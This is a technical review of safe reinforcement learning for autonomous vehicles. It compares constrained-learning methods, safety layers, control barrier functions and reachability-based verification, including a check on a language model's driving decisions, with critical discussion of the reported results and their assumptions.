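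Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider the remaining probability of unsafe states unacceptable for driving, so in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* they add a short-term constraint to the long-term one. Zhang and colleagues instead train a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state. They argue that a single multiplier makes the policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. However, changing the network's output for one state also changes it for similar states, which makes the oscillations worse. They therefore add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multipliers are still adjusting.

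### Results on recorded traffic

A policy might need less caution if it could tell how soon a collision or departure from the road was coming. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) trains a network to estimate how many steps remain before the next such violation, up to 60 steps ahead. The training targets come from counting back from each violation in completed drives. The policy receives the estimate along with its usual observations.

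They trained each of five constrained algorithms with and without this network, for 3.84 million steps on 5,000 scenes. The scenes came from either the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, or nuPlan's Boston recordings, and the simulated traffic reacted to the ego vehicle. The table shows how the network changed the results on 1,000 other scenes from the same dataset. Success is the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination. The cost is 2 for each collision or departure from the road at a given step, added up over the drive.

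| Algorithm and how it enforces the limit | Waymo: success | Waymo: cost | nuPlan: success | nuPlan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian (multiplier) | 81% → 90% | 2.03 → 1.54 | 72% → 66% | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID (multiplier with PID update) | 67% → 92% | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71% | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| P3O (penalty on cost above the limit) | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25 | 78% → 85% | 3.24 → 2.75 |
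| CPO (restricts each policy update) | 88% → 82% | 2.00 → 1.52 | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| OnCRPO (switches between reward and cost) | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60 | 92% → 74% | 1.56 → 3.52 |

Success and cost both improved in four of the ten comparisons, but both gains were statistically significant in only two: PPO-Lagrangian on Waymo and P3O on nuPlan. Success and cost both fell in three comparisons and both rose in two. In the remaining one, OnCRPO on nuPlan, success fell and cost rose. The significance tests compare scenes, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

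Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the added network for safety-critical use because it reduced the cost consistently. The nuPlan results make this recommendation doubtful, because the average cost fell by about a quarter while the share of drives in which the car left the road rose from 9 to 21 per cent. A few very bad drives can dominate the average cost, so the average can fall even as more drives go wrong. All the trained policies were also far from human performance. Replays of the recorded human drives had average costs of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan, while the lowest cost in the table is 1.15.

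### Several hazards at once

A single cost cannot distinguish between hazards that call for opposite reactions. If a cyclist cuts in ahead while another car follows closely, braking reduces one risk and increases the other. If each hazard has its own constraint, the resulting policy updates can partly cancel out. Safety and speed also conflict. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) calculate one policy update for safety and one for speed, then combine them so that they conflict as little as possible. They report efficient driving with almost no violations in simulated multi-lane traffic.

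Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, staged the cyclist's dilemma at an intersection in CARLA, a driving simulator. A cyclist runs a red light and either rushes across (40 per cent of the time), yields (30 per cent), or slows down and then goes (30 per cent). One car follows the ego vehicle at a distance of one metre, and another drives alongside. The researchers multiplied the effect of each constraint on the policy by a weight between 0 and 1:

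w = σ(ln λ + ρ + 3Δ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), λ is the constraint's multiplier, ρ is a fixed priority, and Δ measures how much the current action adds to the risk. The priority is 0 for the cyclist and −2 for the car behind. If λ = 1 and Δ = 0 for both, the cyclist gets a weight of 0.5 and the car behind 0.12. When an action becomes dangerous, Δ raises the weight at once, whereas λ changes only between rounds of training.

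| | Hit cyclist | Hit car behind | Hit car alongside | All collisions | Average speed | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraints | 36% | 0% | 8% | 44% | 14.2 km/h | 4.00 m/s³ |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 16% | 6% | 1% | 23% | 11.2 km/h | 3.29 m/s³ |
| With adaptive weights | 2% | 3% | 4% | 9% | 13.3 km/h | 4.66 m/s³ |

Adding ordinary constraints to PPO nearly halved the collisions but made the car about a fifth slower. It also introduced collisions with the car behind, probably because the ego vehicle slowed down more for the cyclist. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, the adaptive weights improved both safety and speed but made the ride less comfortable, raising jerk by about 40 per cent. Much of the safety gain came from the priorities the researchers set by hand. When all three hazards had the same priority, the collision rate was 18 per cent.

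With about 100 test drives per method, the difference between 23 and 9 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker against the best competing variant of PPO-Lagrangian, which collided in 16.5 per cent of drives. The final policy also appears to have exceeded its own limits. Each collision had a cost of 50, so the limit of 0.1 for each hazard allowed one collision in 500 drives. The measured rates of 2 to 4 per cent are 10 to 20 times higher. The multipliers were updated only 20 times, once every 200,000 steps over four million steps of training, so they may not have had time to become large enough.

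### Collisions during training

A method whose final policy stays within its limit can still exceed that limit many times during training. Lian and colleagues started their multipliers at 0.001, so the first policies trained almost as if there were no constraints. A multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded its limit. According to *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Lagrangian methods are therefore safe only asymptotically, as training nears its end, and guarantee little about earlier policies.

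*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated highway traffic, comparing plain DQN and a Lagrangian version of it with a new framework. The framework changes the objective by rewarding speed only while the car keeps safe distances. It also uses a rule to check whether the distances allow each action before the car carries it out. If they do not, another network proposes one of the remaining actions. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision. In the adversarial version, neighbouring cars sometimes force their way into the ego vehicle's lane.

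| Scenario | Plain DQN, deployed | Lagrangian, training | Lagrangian, deployed | Framework, training | Framework, deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 84.6% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 18.6% | 40.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 5.0% | 79.2% | 37.9% | 100% | 92.9% |

The Lagrangian policy crashed in about one in ten training episodes on the two-lane road and about four in five when learning to exit the highway. After training, it was far safer than plain DQN on the two-lane road but crashed more often than DQN when merging and exiting. It never took the exit, while the framework did so in 80.2 per cent of attempts and was also safer. The Lagrangian method was only a baseline in this study, and more careful tuning might have improved its results.

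Most of the framework's safety seems to come from restricting actions. In the adversarial two-lane scenario, removing the networks that replace unsafe actions cut the share of episodes without a collision from 92.9 to 38.8 per cent. Removing the rule-based reward instead cut it only to 87.1 per cent, but more than halved the driving performance score. In adversarial traffic with more lanes, even the full framework collided in 13.4 per cent of episodes, and it drove about 9 per cent more slowly than in normal traffic.

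### Learning without a verified traffic model

The main argument for penalties and constraints is that they need only a simulator, whereas a hard guarantee needs a traffic model proven to cover everything a cyclist might do. However, if real cyclists behave differently from simulated ones, the collision rates measured in simulation may no longer apply.

These methods can therefore train in traffic too complicated for an exhaustive calculation like that of Bouton and colleagues, whose intersection had only one other car and one pedestrian. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained on Waymo scenes with an average of 85 vehicles and 12 pedestrians. Designers can also penalize or constrain anything the simulator can measure, such as tailgating or the severity of a likely impact.

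The finished planner can also be fast. Lian and colleagues use their adaptive weights only during training, so the deployed car runs just the policy network. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's prediction network, however, must run while the car is driving, and it takes 52 milliseconds per estimate, about half the time available to a planner that makes ten decisions a second.

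## Safety layers: checking each action before it is carried out

Penalties and constraints make a policy less likely to choose a dangerous action, but if it chooses one anyway, the vehicle carries it out. A safety layer sits between the policy and the vehicle and lets through only actions verified as safe under stated assumptions. The distance rule in Yan and colleagues' highway framework was a simple check of this kind. Because the layer checks every action, it can prevent collisions from the first training episode, when the policy still acts almost at random.

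### The safety function

Krasowski and colleagues describe the check as a safety function φ(s, a) of the present state s and a proposed action a. It returns 1 if the program can verify the action as safe and 0 otherwise. It may return 0 for a safe action, for instance because the proof relies on a simplified model, but it must never return 1 for an unsafe one. A function that rejects too many safe actions is still correct, but it may leave the car with no permitted action except standing at the side of the road.

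Avoiding a collision at the next step isn't enough. A car that is doing 50 km/h one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it has no safe action left. For φ(s, a) to be 1, every state s′ that the vehicle could reach by taking action a must therefore meet two conditions:

- s′ satisfies all the safety requirements.
- In s′ there is again at least one action a′ with φ(s′, a′) = 1.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose that the vehicle starts in a state with a verified action and takes that action. By the first condition, the next state is safe, and by the second, that state also has a verified action. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the vehicle stays safe until the episode ends. The argument does not depend on how the policy works, so it holds for both untrained and trained networks. The guarantee fails if the vehicle starts in a state with no verified action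 or reaches a state that the model did not include among the possible ones.

The second condition seems to require looking ahead forever, because each check depends on the next, but there are two common ways to avoid this. Engineers can compute in advance a set of states that the vehicle can always stay within, despite any disturbances within given limits, and then check only that the next state is in this set. Alternatively, the program can plan a few seconds ahead to a state known to remain safe, such as standing still where stopping is allowed. Planning ahead is usually more practical in traffic, because the safe states change whenever other vehicles move.

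### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose a policy chooses between accelerating, holding speed and braking with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the safety function rejects accelerating. A safety layer can respond in three ways.

Action masking removes the rejected actions before the policy chooses. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

π_masked(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / (sum of π(a′ | s) over all verified actions a′)

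The car now holds its speed with probability 0.75 and brakes with probability 0.25. With DQN, the policy picks the verified action with the highest estimated return. Training also excludes unverified actions when estimating the value of the next state. Masking doesn't change the relative preferences among the verified actions, so it disrupts learning only slightly. However, the program has to check every listed action at every step.

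Checking every action is impossible when the policy outputs a continuous value such as an acceleration. Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the range of outputs linearly to fit inside the range verified as safe, but their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. If a car can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² and only braking at 2 m/s² or more is safe, the full range is centred on zero but the safe range, from −8 to −2 m/s², is centred on −5 m/s², so the method cannot be used. Such situations are common in driving, which makes this a serious limitation.

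Action replacement lets the policy choose freely and swaps the action if it fails the check:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

The replacement ψ(s) can be a random verified action or a fixed fail-safe one, such as full braking. Using a fail-safe action needs the least computation when time is short, because the program does not have to compute which other actions are safe. The drawback of both options is that the policy's experience then contains many emergency stops or random actions that it did not select.

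Action projection looks for the verified action closest to the proposed one:

executed action = the â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the car has to brake at 1 m/s² or more, projection makes it brake at exactly 1 m/s², whereas a fail-safe replacement might brake at 8 m/s². Projection changes the action as little as possible, but it requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, and small numerical errors can leave the solver without a solution. It also puts the vehicle at the edge of what the program can verify. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave hardly any verified actions.

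After the safety layer replaces or projects an action, the designer has to decide which action the policy should learn from. If the policy proposed accelerating and the car braked instead, recording the good outcome under "accelerate" gives the policy no reason to stop proposing it. Recording it under "brake" is accurate, but PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, so this option suits algorithms such as DQN better. The designer can also record the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward each time the layer intervenes.

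### A comparison on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) steady in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and every method used the same set of safe states. None of the protected policies violated the safety requirements during training, while the unprotected ones still did after their rewards had levelled off.

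On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random verified ones gave a higher average reward than projection or masking, and the safety layer intervened less often. Adding a fixed penalty for each intervention helped further, and both replacement and projection then did better than the average unprotected policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend fail-safe replacement with a penalty, which is simple and was among the best methods in their tests.

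It's unclear whether this ranking holds for cars. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to transfer because engineers often reduce complex machines to simple models with a disturbance term. But neither task included other agents that move on their own. Safety and success also coincide for a hovering quadrotor, whereas a car that stands still is safe but never reaches its destination. Masking works well when there is a short list of actions, so its poor results here may partly reflect the restriction to centred ranges.

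### Verifying a driving action

For a car, the hard part of the safety function is accounting for everything that other road users might do. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, describes a way to do this while the car is driving. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Predict the other vehicles.** For each one, the program computes a reachable set, which contains all states the vehicle could occupy at a given time under stated limits on its motion. Some limits are physical, such as a maximum acceleration. Others come from traffic law, such as the speed limit and the ban on entering lanes for oncoming traffic. The result is an area of road that the vehicle might occupy at each moment, and the program makes this area too large rather than too small.
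2. **Attach a fail-safe manoeuvre.** The program takes the first part of the intended trajectory and adds a manoeuvre that branches off from it, such as braking to a standstill. This manoeuvre has to end in a state that remains safe indefinitely.
3. **Check for overlap.** At every moment of the combined plan, the area covered by the ego vehicle must stay clear of every area that another road user might occupy.

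If the plan passes, the car drives the first part while the program tries to verify the next plan. If the program can't verify it, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre, which has already passed the check. The car therefore always has a verified next action, as the induction argument requires.

Verifying only a short part of a manoeuvre at a time keeps the ego vehicle from being too cautious, because reachable sets grow quickly. A car on a motorway that can speed up or brake at 10 m/s² could be 0.8 m ahead of or behind its expected position after 0.4 seconds, but 20 m after two seconds. Suppose the ego vehicle is about to pass a lorry in the next lane. The lorry could change lanes within four seconds, so its predicted area blocks both lanes and the program cannot verify the whole manoeuvre. It may still be able to verify the first 0.4 seconds followed by braking behind the lorry. If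 the lorry has stayed in its lane by then, the program makes a new prediction from the lorry's new position and the ego vehicle can go a little further.

The layer works with any planner whose trajectories the car can physically follow. Pek validated it in more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7 Series and in simulation, where some planners ignored other traffic.

### A safe distance

When one car follows another, the fail-safe manoeuvre is usually to brake in the same lane. The safe distance is the smallest gap from which this works even if the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

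d = v·t + v²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L)

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, b is its maximum braking, and t is the delay before its brakes act. The leader's speed and maximum braking are v_L and b_L. The first two terms give the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop, and the last gives the leader's stopping distance.

For example, an ego vehicle might be travelling at 15 m/s behind a leader at 10 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle's brakes act after a delay of 0.4 seconds. The ego vehicle covers 6 m during the delay and 14.1 m while braking. The leader stops within 6.3 m, so the safe distance is about 13.8 m. If the ego vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², its braking distance doubles to 28.1 m and the safe distance rises to about 27.9 m.

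The program has to assume values for b and b_L, and a wrong value can invalidate the proof. A car that keeps 13.8 m but can brake at only 4 m/s² would hit the leader. A cautious value avoids this but reduces functionality, because a car that needs 28 m will find fewer gaps to merge into. The formula also compares only where the vehicles stop, which is sufficient as long as the ego vehicle cannot brake harder than the leader. If it can, the two might collide before stopping even though their stopping points are far enough apart.

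### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the search for a fail-safe manoeuvre with a limit on what the car may do right now. It is a function h of the state that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in all others. The car must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

at all times, where γ is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. A car that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore never leaves the safe states.

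Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, applied this to motorway driving. For the vehicle ahead, h is the actual gap minus the safe distance, which Wang simplifies by setting the delay to zero and giving both vehicles the same maximum braking b. If the leader may brake fully at any moment, the condition becomes a limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration u:

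u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With v = 15 m/s, b = 8 m/s² and γ = 3 (Wang's default for safe states), a car with a margin of 5 m may hold its speed but not accelerate. With a margin of 2 m it must brake at 4.8 m/s² or more, and with no margin it must brake fully. A smaller γ makes the car react earlier but raises the chance that no action satisfies all the constraints at once.

Similar functions cover the vehicle behind, lane boundaries, the speed limit and tyre grip. Each condition is linear in the car's acceleration and turning rate, so projection becomes a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. However, Krasowski and colleagues point out that finding h is not trivial, especially when obstacles move. Wang's functions apply only to motorways.

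Wang trained planners on the highD dataset of vehicle movements filmed by drone on German motorways. The table shows how the planners performed on other highD scenes and in SUMO, a traffic simulator where the other vehicles react. Planners with a "correction penalty" received a reward that fell in proportion to how much the safety layer had to change each action.

| Planner | highD: collisions | highD: goal reached | SUMO: collisions | SUMO: goal reached |
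|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 3.07% | 83.4% | 0.89% | 88.0% |
| Safety layer | 0% | 93.2% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Safety layer and correction penalty | 0% | 88.1% | 0% | 82.4% |
| Safety layer, removed after training | 29.3% | 47.7% | 4.49% | 35.3% |
| Safety layer and correction penalty, layer removed after training | 4.33% | 90.0% | 0.77% | 81.8% |

On highD, the layer improved both safety and functionality. Wang suggests that the policy learned to reach the goal more easily because it didn't also have to learn to avoid collisions. In SUMO, the same layer cut the goal-reaching rate by 19 percentage points, or by about 6 with the correction penalty. Wang's abstract claims that the protected planner reaches the goal as often as an unprotected one, but these results support that only for the recorded traffic in highD.

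The last two rows show that a policy can come to rely on its safety layer. When the layer was removed, a policy trained without a correction penalty collided on highD nearly ten times as often as a policy that had never had a layer. The penalty largely prevented this.

Wang also compares projection with masking in driving. An earlier planner from the same group masked unsafe lane changes. It had no collisions on highD either, but it reached the goal in only 85.7 per cent of scenes. Krasowski and colleagues caution that the earlier planner's short list of actions may explain the difference.

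### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter also changes the proposed action as little as possible, but it uses a complete plan to decide what is safe. At each step, it searches for a sequence of actions that starts close to the proposed one, keeps every predicted state within the safety limits and ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. The vehicle carries out only the first action, and then the filter plans again. If it finds no solution, the vehicle continues with the rest of the previous plan. The terminal set has the same role as the end of a fail-safe manoeuvre. In traffic, the terminal set may have to change over time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to preserve the guarantee when it does.

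*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) applies such a filter to a simulated drifting car, which slides through bends with its rear tyres at the limit of their grip. The policy sets the curvature of the path that a separate controller follows. The filter predicts the car's motion ten steps ahead and adjusts this curvature to keep the car within 1.5 m of the reference path. With the filter, the average distance from the path was 26 per cent lower and the average heading error about 42 per cent lower than with the same planner alone. Training took 15 per cent longer, just over 19 hours instead of just under 17.

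However, the filter did not guarantee safety. Early in training, the car still drifted 5 m from the path, the distance at which an episode ends prematurely. One likely reason is that the filter assumes constant speed, sideslip and yaw rate over its planning horizon, which poorly describes a car losing control. Its formula also has no terminal set, so a plan can satisfy every constraint for ten steps and still end in a state from which the car leaves the path. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a time-critical application could drop the filter after enough training, but given Wang's results, this would need a separate test.

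### Reachable sets on recorded motorway traffic

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff built a layer that combines projection with the verification of a complete plan. The policy outputs a two-second sequence of control inputs. The layer first computes where other vehicles could be during those two seconds and which positions the ego vehicle could reach without touching them. It also computes which final states are invariably safe, meaning that the car can remain safe from then on. Here, a state is invariably safe if the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and, when it enters another lane, from the vehicle behind. An optimiser then finds the sequence closest to the policy's output that stays within the collision-free area and ends in an invariably safe state.

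The prediction combines three limits on each vehicle: its maximum acceleration, the rules for its lane, and the duty of certain vehicles to keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle. When the program detects that a driver has broken one of these rules, it relaxes or drops that limit. If the optimiser finds no solution, the ego vehicle follows its previous plan to the end, and then an emergency planner either brakes or accelerates fully.

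Wang and Althoff compared this reachable-set layer with Wang's barrier functions by giving both random actions, which test them more harshly than a trained policy would. They varied the planning horizon from 0.04 to 4 seconds. As the horizon grew, the ego vehicle caused a collision or left the road in a larger share of runs with the barrier functions, but in none with the reachable sets. The barrier functions assume that the vehicles ahead brake fully in their own lanes. This covers what a car can do in 0.4 seconds, but in one example a neighbouring car had moved partly into another lane after one second, which put it outside the predicted area but still inside the reachable set. The comparison is somewhat unfair to barrier functions, because Wang designed them for a single time step and had to extend them for longer horizons, but it shows that a prediction that is safe for one step may not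 be safe for a whole plan.

The random actions also show how often the guarantee applies. Of 2,816 highD scenes, 17.6 per cent had no verified plan at the start. In another 11.5 per cent, other vehicles caused a collision. These collisions do not count against legal safety, and many may have happened only because the replayed vehicles cannot react. Wang and Althoff removed 464 scenes with an infeasible start before training a policy. In the remaining scenes, the protected policy never caused a collision or left the road during training. It also learned much faster than an unprotected policy, which almost always crashed or left the road during the first third of its training.

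This layer needs more computation than a barrier function. It took 473 milliseconds on average on a server processor, but the car was meant to replan every 400 milliseconds. Predicting the other vehicles took 185 of those 473 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff expect to reduce the total by removing the Python interfaces between their modules.

The time needed for the prediction grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, because the program handles each one separately. It therefore avoids the problem in Bouton and colleagues' calculation, where the number of states multiplies as vehicles are added. This speed depends on using simple shapes and overestimating what each vehicle can do. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which can handle sets of almost any shape, is infeasible for systems with more than four state variables.

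### Checking the decisions of a language model

Because the check doesn't depend on how the planner works, it can also protect planners that were not trained with reinforcement learning. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies it to a large language model that receives a written description of the traffic and ranks possible driving actions. Each action combines one of four speed commands (keep, accelerate, decelerate, stop) with one of three lane commands (stay, left, right).

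SanDRA translates each action into temporal logic, the notation that WiseMove uses for traffic rules. For example, "accelerate" becomes G(a > 0.2 m/s²), and moving to the left lane becomes FG(in left lane), meaning the car eventually enters that lane and stays there. SanDRA then computes all the states the car could reach while performing the action and avoiding the areas other vehicles are predicted to occupy. If no such state is left at some point before the end of the planning horizon, it rejects the action and tries the next one on the list. If every action fails, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

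In one SanDRA example, a car approaches a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user has told the language model to "drive faster". The model ranks accelerating into the right lane first, but the car would then run out of reachable states after 2.4 seconds because of the vehicle ahead. The second suggestion, moving right at the same speed, also fails, so SanDRA selects the third, slowing down in the current lane.

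SanDRA overestimates the reachable states of both the ego vehicle and the other vehicles. This is cautious for the other vehicles but lenient for the ego vehicle, because its set may include states it can't reach. If the ego vehicle's set is empty, the action is impossible, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that the car can drive a safe trajectory. The guarantee therefore depends on the fail-safe trajectory, which the program computes in parallel.

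Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving agent in which a language model reviews its own decisions. They ran each version 30 times in a motorway simulator at each of three traffic settings. The table shows the results for dense traffic on four lanes. "Most likely" predictions assume that other vehicles keep their speed, while "set-based" predictions cover every legal movement those vehicles could make. In two versions, SanDRA also had to check compliance with formal rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed.

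| Version | Runs without a collision | Distance travelled | Time steps with fail-safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, most likely | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, most likely, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, set-based | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, set-based, with traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

Set-based prediction prevented all collisions in all three settings, and in this one it shortened the distance by only about 5 per cent compared with most likely predictions, but it caused more unnecessary braking. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance much more, by 16 to 25 per cent depending on the setting. Part of this loss arose because most runs started with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, so it first had to brake hard to restore the legal following distance. DiLu's average distance is inflated because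 it includes only runs without a collision.

The safety check took 33 milliseconds on average, far less than the language models took to rank the actions. GPT-4o, running in the cloud, took 5.56 seconds, almost as long as the six seconds of driving in each run. A much smaller model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds, still more than three times the 0.2 seconds between decisions. Checking all 12 actions without a language model was faster than waiting for either model, but the check does not determine which safe action is best.

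## What a formal safety guarantee costs and assumes

A safety layer rejects every action it cannot verify as safe, including some that would have been harmless. The resulting loss of functionality depends on the road. In a project summary, Krasowski reports that masking unsafe actions lowered the goal-reaching rate on motorway recordings by 10 per cent, to 87.5 per cent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, describes an experiment in urban traffic in which a planner with action masking reached its goal only about 30 per cent of the time.

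### Three intersections in Aachen

The researchers used inD, a dataset of traffic filmed by drone at four places in the German city of Aachen. They kept two crossroads, Bendplatz and Frankenburg, and a T-junction at Heckstraße. In each scenario they replaced one recorded vehicle with the ego vehicle, using the recorded vehicle's starting position as the start and its final position as the goal. This gave 4,829 scenarios, and they set aside 30 per cent of them for testing.

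The policy, trained with PPO, chooses from 64 actions. Of these, 63 combine a lane command (left, stay or right), a direction at the next intersection (left, straight on or right) and one of seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s². The last is a fail-safe manoeuvre. The car can turn at intersections, which WiseMove's five options did not allow. A conventional planner converts the chosen action into a trajectory, and the policy normally chooses again after 0.4 seconds.

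Before the agent chooses each action, a mask removes the actions that fail either of two checks. Both checks cover the planned motion followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre, in which the car either brakes fully to a standstill or accelerates fully until it has left the intersection and then brakes.

The lane check requires the whole plan to stay inside an invariably safe braking set, in which the car obeys the speed limit and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. For a lane change, the check also covers all vehicles in the target lane.

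The intersection check uses conflict zones, which are the parts of the ego vehicle's lane that another vehicle could also enter. For each nearby vehicle, the program calculates the earliest time that vehicle could reach the conflict zone and treats the zone as occupied from then on. The ego vehicle must either clear the zone by that time or not enter it.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose another car is stopped at its give-way line, 5 m from the zone. At the program's assumed maximum acceleration of 8 m/s², that car could enter the zone in 1.1 seconds. The ego vehicle is also stopped and has to drive 12 m to clear the zone, which takes 1.9 seconds even if it accelerates at 4 m/s² for 0.4 seconds and then at 8 m/s². The mask therefore rejects pulling out, although the other driver is waiting for the ego vehicle to go. Every later check will give the same result as long as the other car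 stays where it is.

### What each check contributes

Krasowski and colleagues trained a planner with both checks, one with each check alone, and a baseline with neither. The baseline masked only meaningless actions, such as changing to a lane that doesn't exist. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the car reached its goal and, in brackets, the share in which it caused a collision.

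| Planner | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Intersection check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Unmasked baseline | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |

The fully masked car caused no collisions, but it failed to arrive in 70 to 75 per cent of scenarios. The mask is not the only reason, since even the baseline neither arrived nor caused a collision in 48 per cent of scenarios at Frankenburg.

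At the two crossroads, the lane check on its own improved both safety and functionality. The researchers suggest that the policy learns better when it has fewer, safer actions to choose from. At Heckstraße, both measures got worse, but this may well be due to chance. The test set there has only about 288 scenarios, so the increase in the collision rate from 1.4 to 2.4 per cent is about three more collisions. On the training scenarios from the same junction, the lane check slightly improved both measures.

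The intersection check alone reduced the goal-reaching rate everywhere and lowered the collision rate only at Frankenburg. It prevents collisions with crossing traffic but not with the car ahead. The lane check does the reverse, so both were needed to eliminate all collisions.

Combining the checks also made the car more cautious than either check did alone. The lane check raised the goal-reaching rate at Bendplatz by 10 percentage points when added to the baseline, but lowered it by 13 points when added to the intersection check. One likely reason is that the same fail-safe manoeuvre must pass both checks. Inside an intersection, braking may pass the lane check but leave the car standing in a conflict zone, while accelerating out may pass the intersection check but bring the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

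Compared with the lane check alone, the full mask gave up about 24 arrivals for each collision it prevented at Bendplatz, 18 at Heckstraße and 6 at Frankenburg. Krasowski's (2024) dissertation, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, which includes this experiment, attributes the loss mainly to the car waiting until the intersection is certain to be free. The reward may also have made the policy more cautious. The policy earned 50 points for arriving and lost 10 for running out of time, but it also lost 10 whenever no regular action passed the checks, a penalty it could avoid by keeping away from busy intersections.

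### What the zero rests on

The proof behind the zero in the table applies only under certain conditions, and the researchers chose scenarios that met them:

- The planner knew the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and nothing blocked its view.
- The researchers removed pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings.
- The proof assumes that no vehicle accelerates or brakes at more than 8 m/s². It also relies on the ego vehicle being able to brake as hard as planned, which may not be true on a wet road.
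- The researchers dropped scenarios in which the ego vehicle's starting state was not invariably safe.
- They also dropped scenarios in which another vehicle appeared close to the ego vehicle during the first planning cycle. The first check could not have taken such a vehicle into account.
- They left out the fourth location, a more complex T-junction at Neuköllner Strasse. Their program did not consider traffic signs or lights, and the masked car mostly stopped there without reaching its goal.

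Most of these conditions limit the safety claim. The proof doesn't cover a cyclist at Bendplatz or a car that pulls out from behind a parked lorry. The researchers also dropped scenarios because of the starting state, though a car on a real road can't skip such situations. They don't say how many they dropped, but the number may have been substantial, as it was in Wang and Althoff's motorway experiment.

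Leaving out Neuköllner Strasse overstates the planner's functionality, because the masked car's goal-reaching rate of 25 to 30 per cent is averaged only over junctions where the method worked at least some of the time.

The guarantee also depends on each safety check finishing in time. The program starts each check one time step before it needs the result, which would give a real car 0.04 seconds to finish. Krasowski acknowledges that the dissertation's methods assume instantaneous computation. The researchers also say their Python code would have to become more efficient before real use.

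### Legal safety

The collision rates in the table exclude collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as when another car rear-ended it. Some of these may be artefacts of the recordings, because replayed cars cannot react. A very cautious planner is probably hit this way more often than the baseline, but the table does not show how often it happened.

Leaving these collisions out is consistent with the guarantee, which covers legal safety. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) write in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* that a legally safe vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. According to Pek's dissertation, if a collision does occur, another road user must therefore have broken a rule.

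Legal safety is weaker than avoiding every accident that the car could have avoided. Suppose a driver approaches a red light too fast to stop. An attentive human on the crossing road might notice and wait. A car whose planner is proven safe on the assumption that drivers stop at red lights could enter the intersection, be hit, and still count as legally safe. Pek's method detects when another road user has broken a rule, but by then there may be no safe manoeuvre left.

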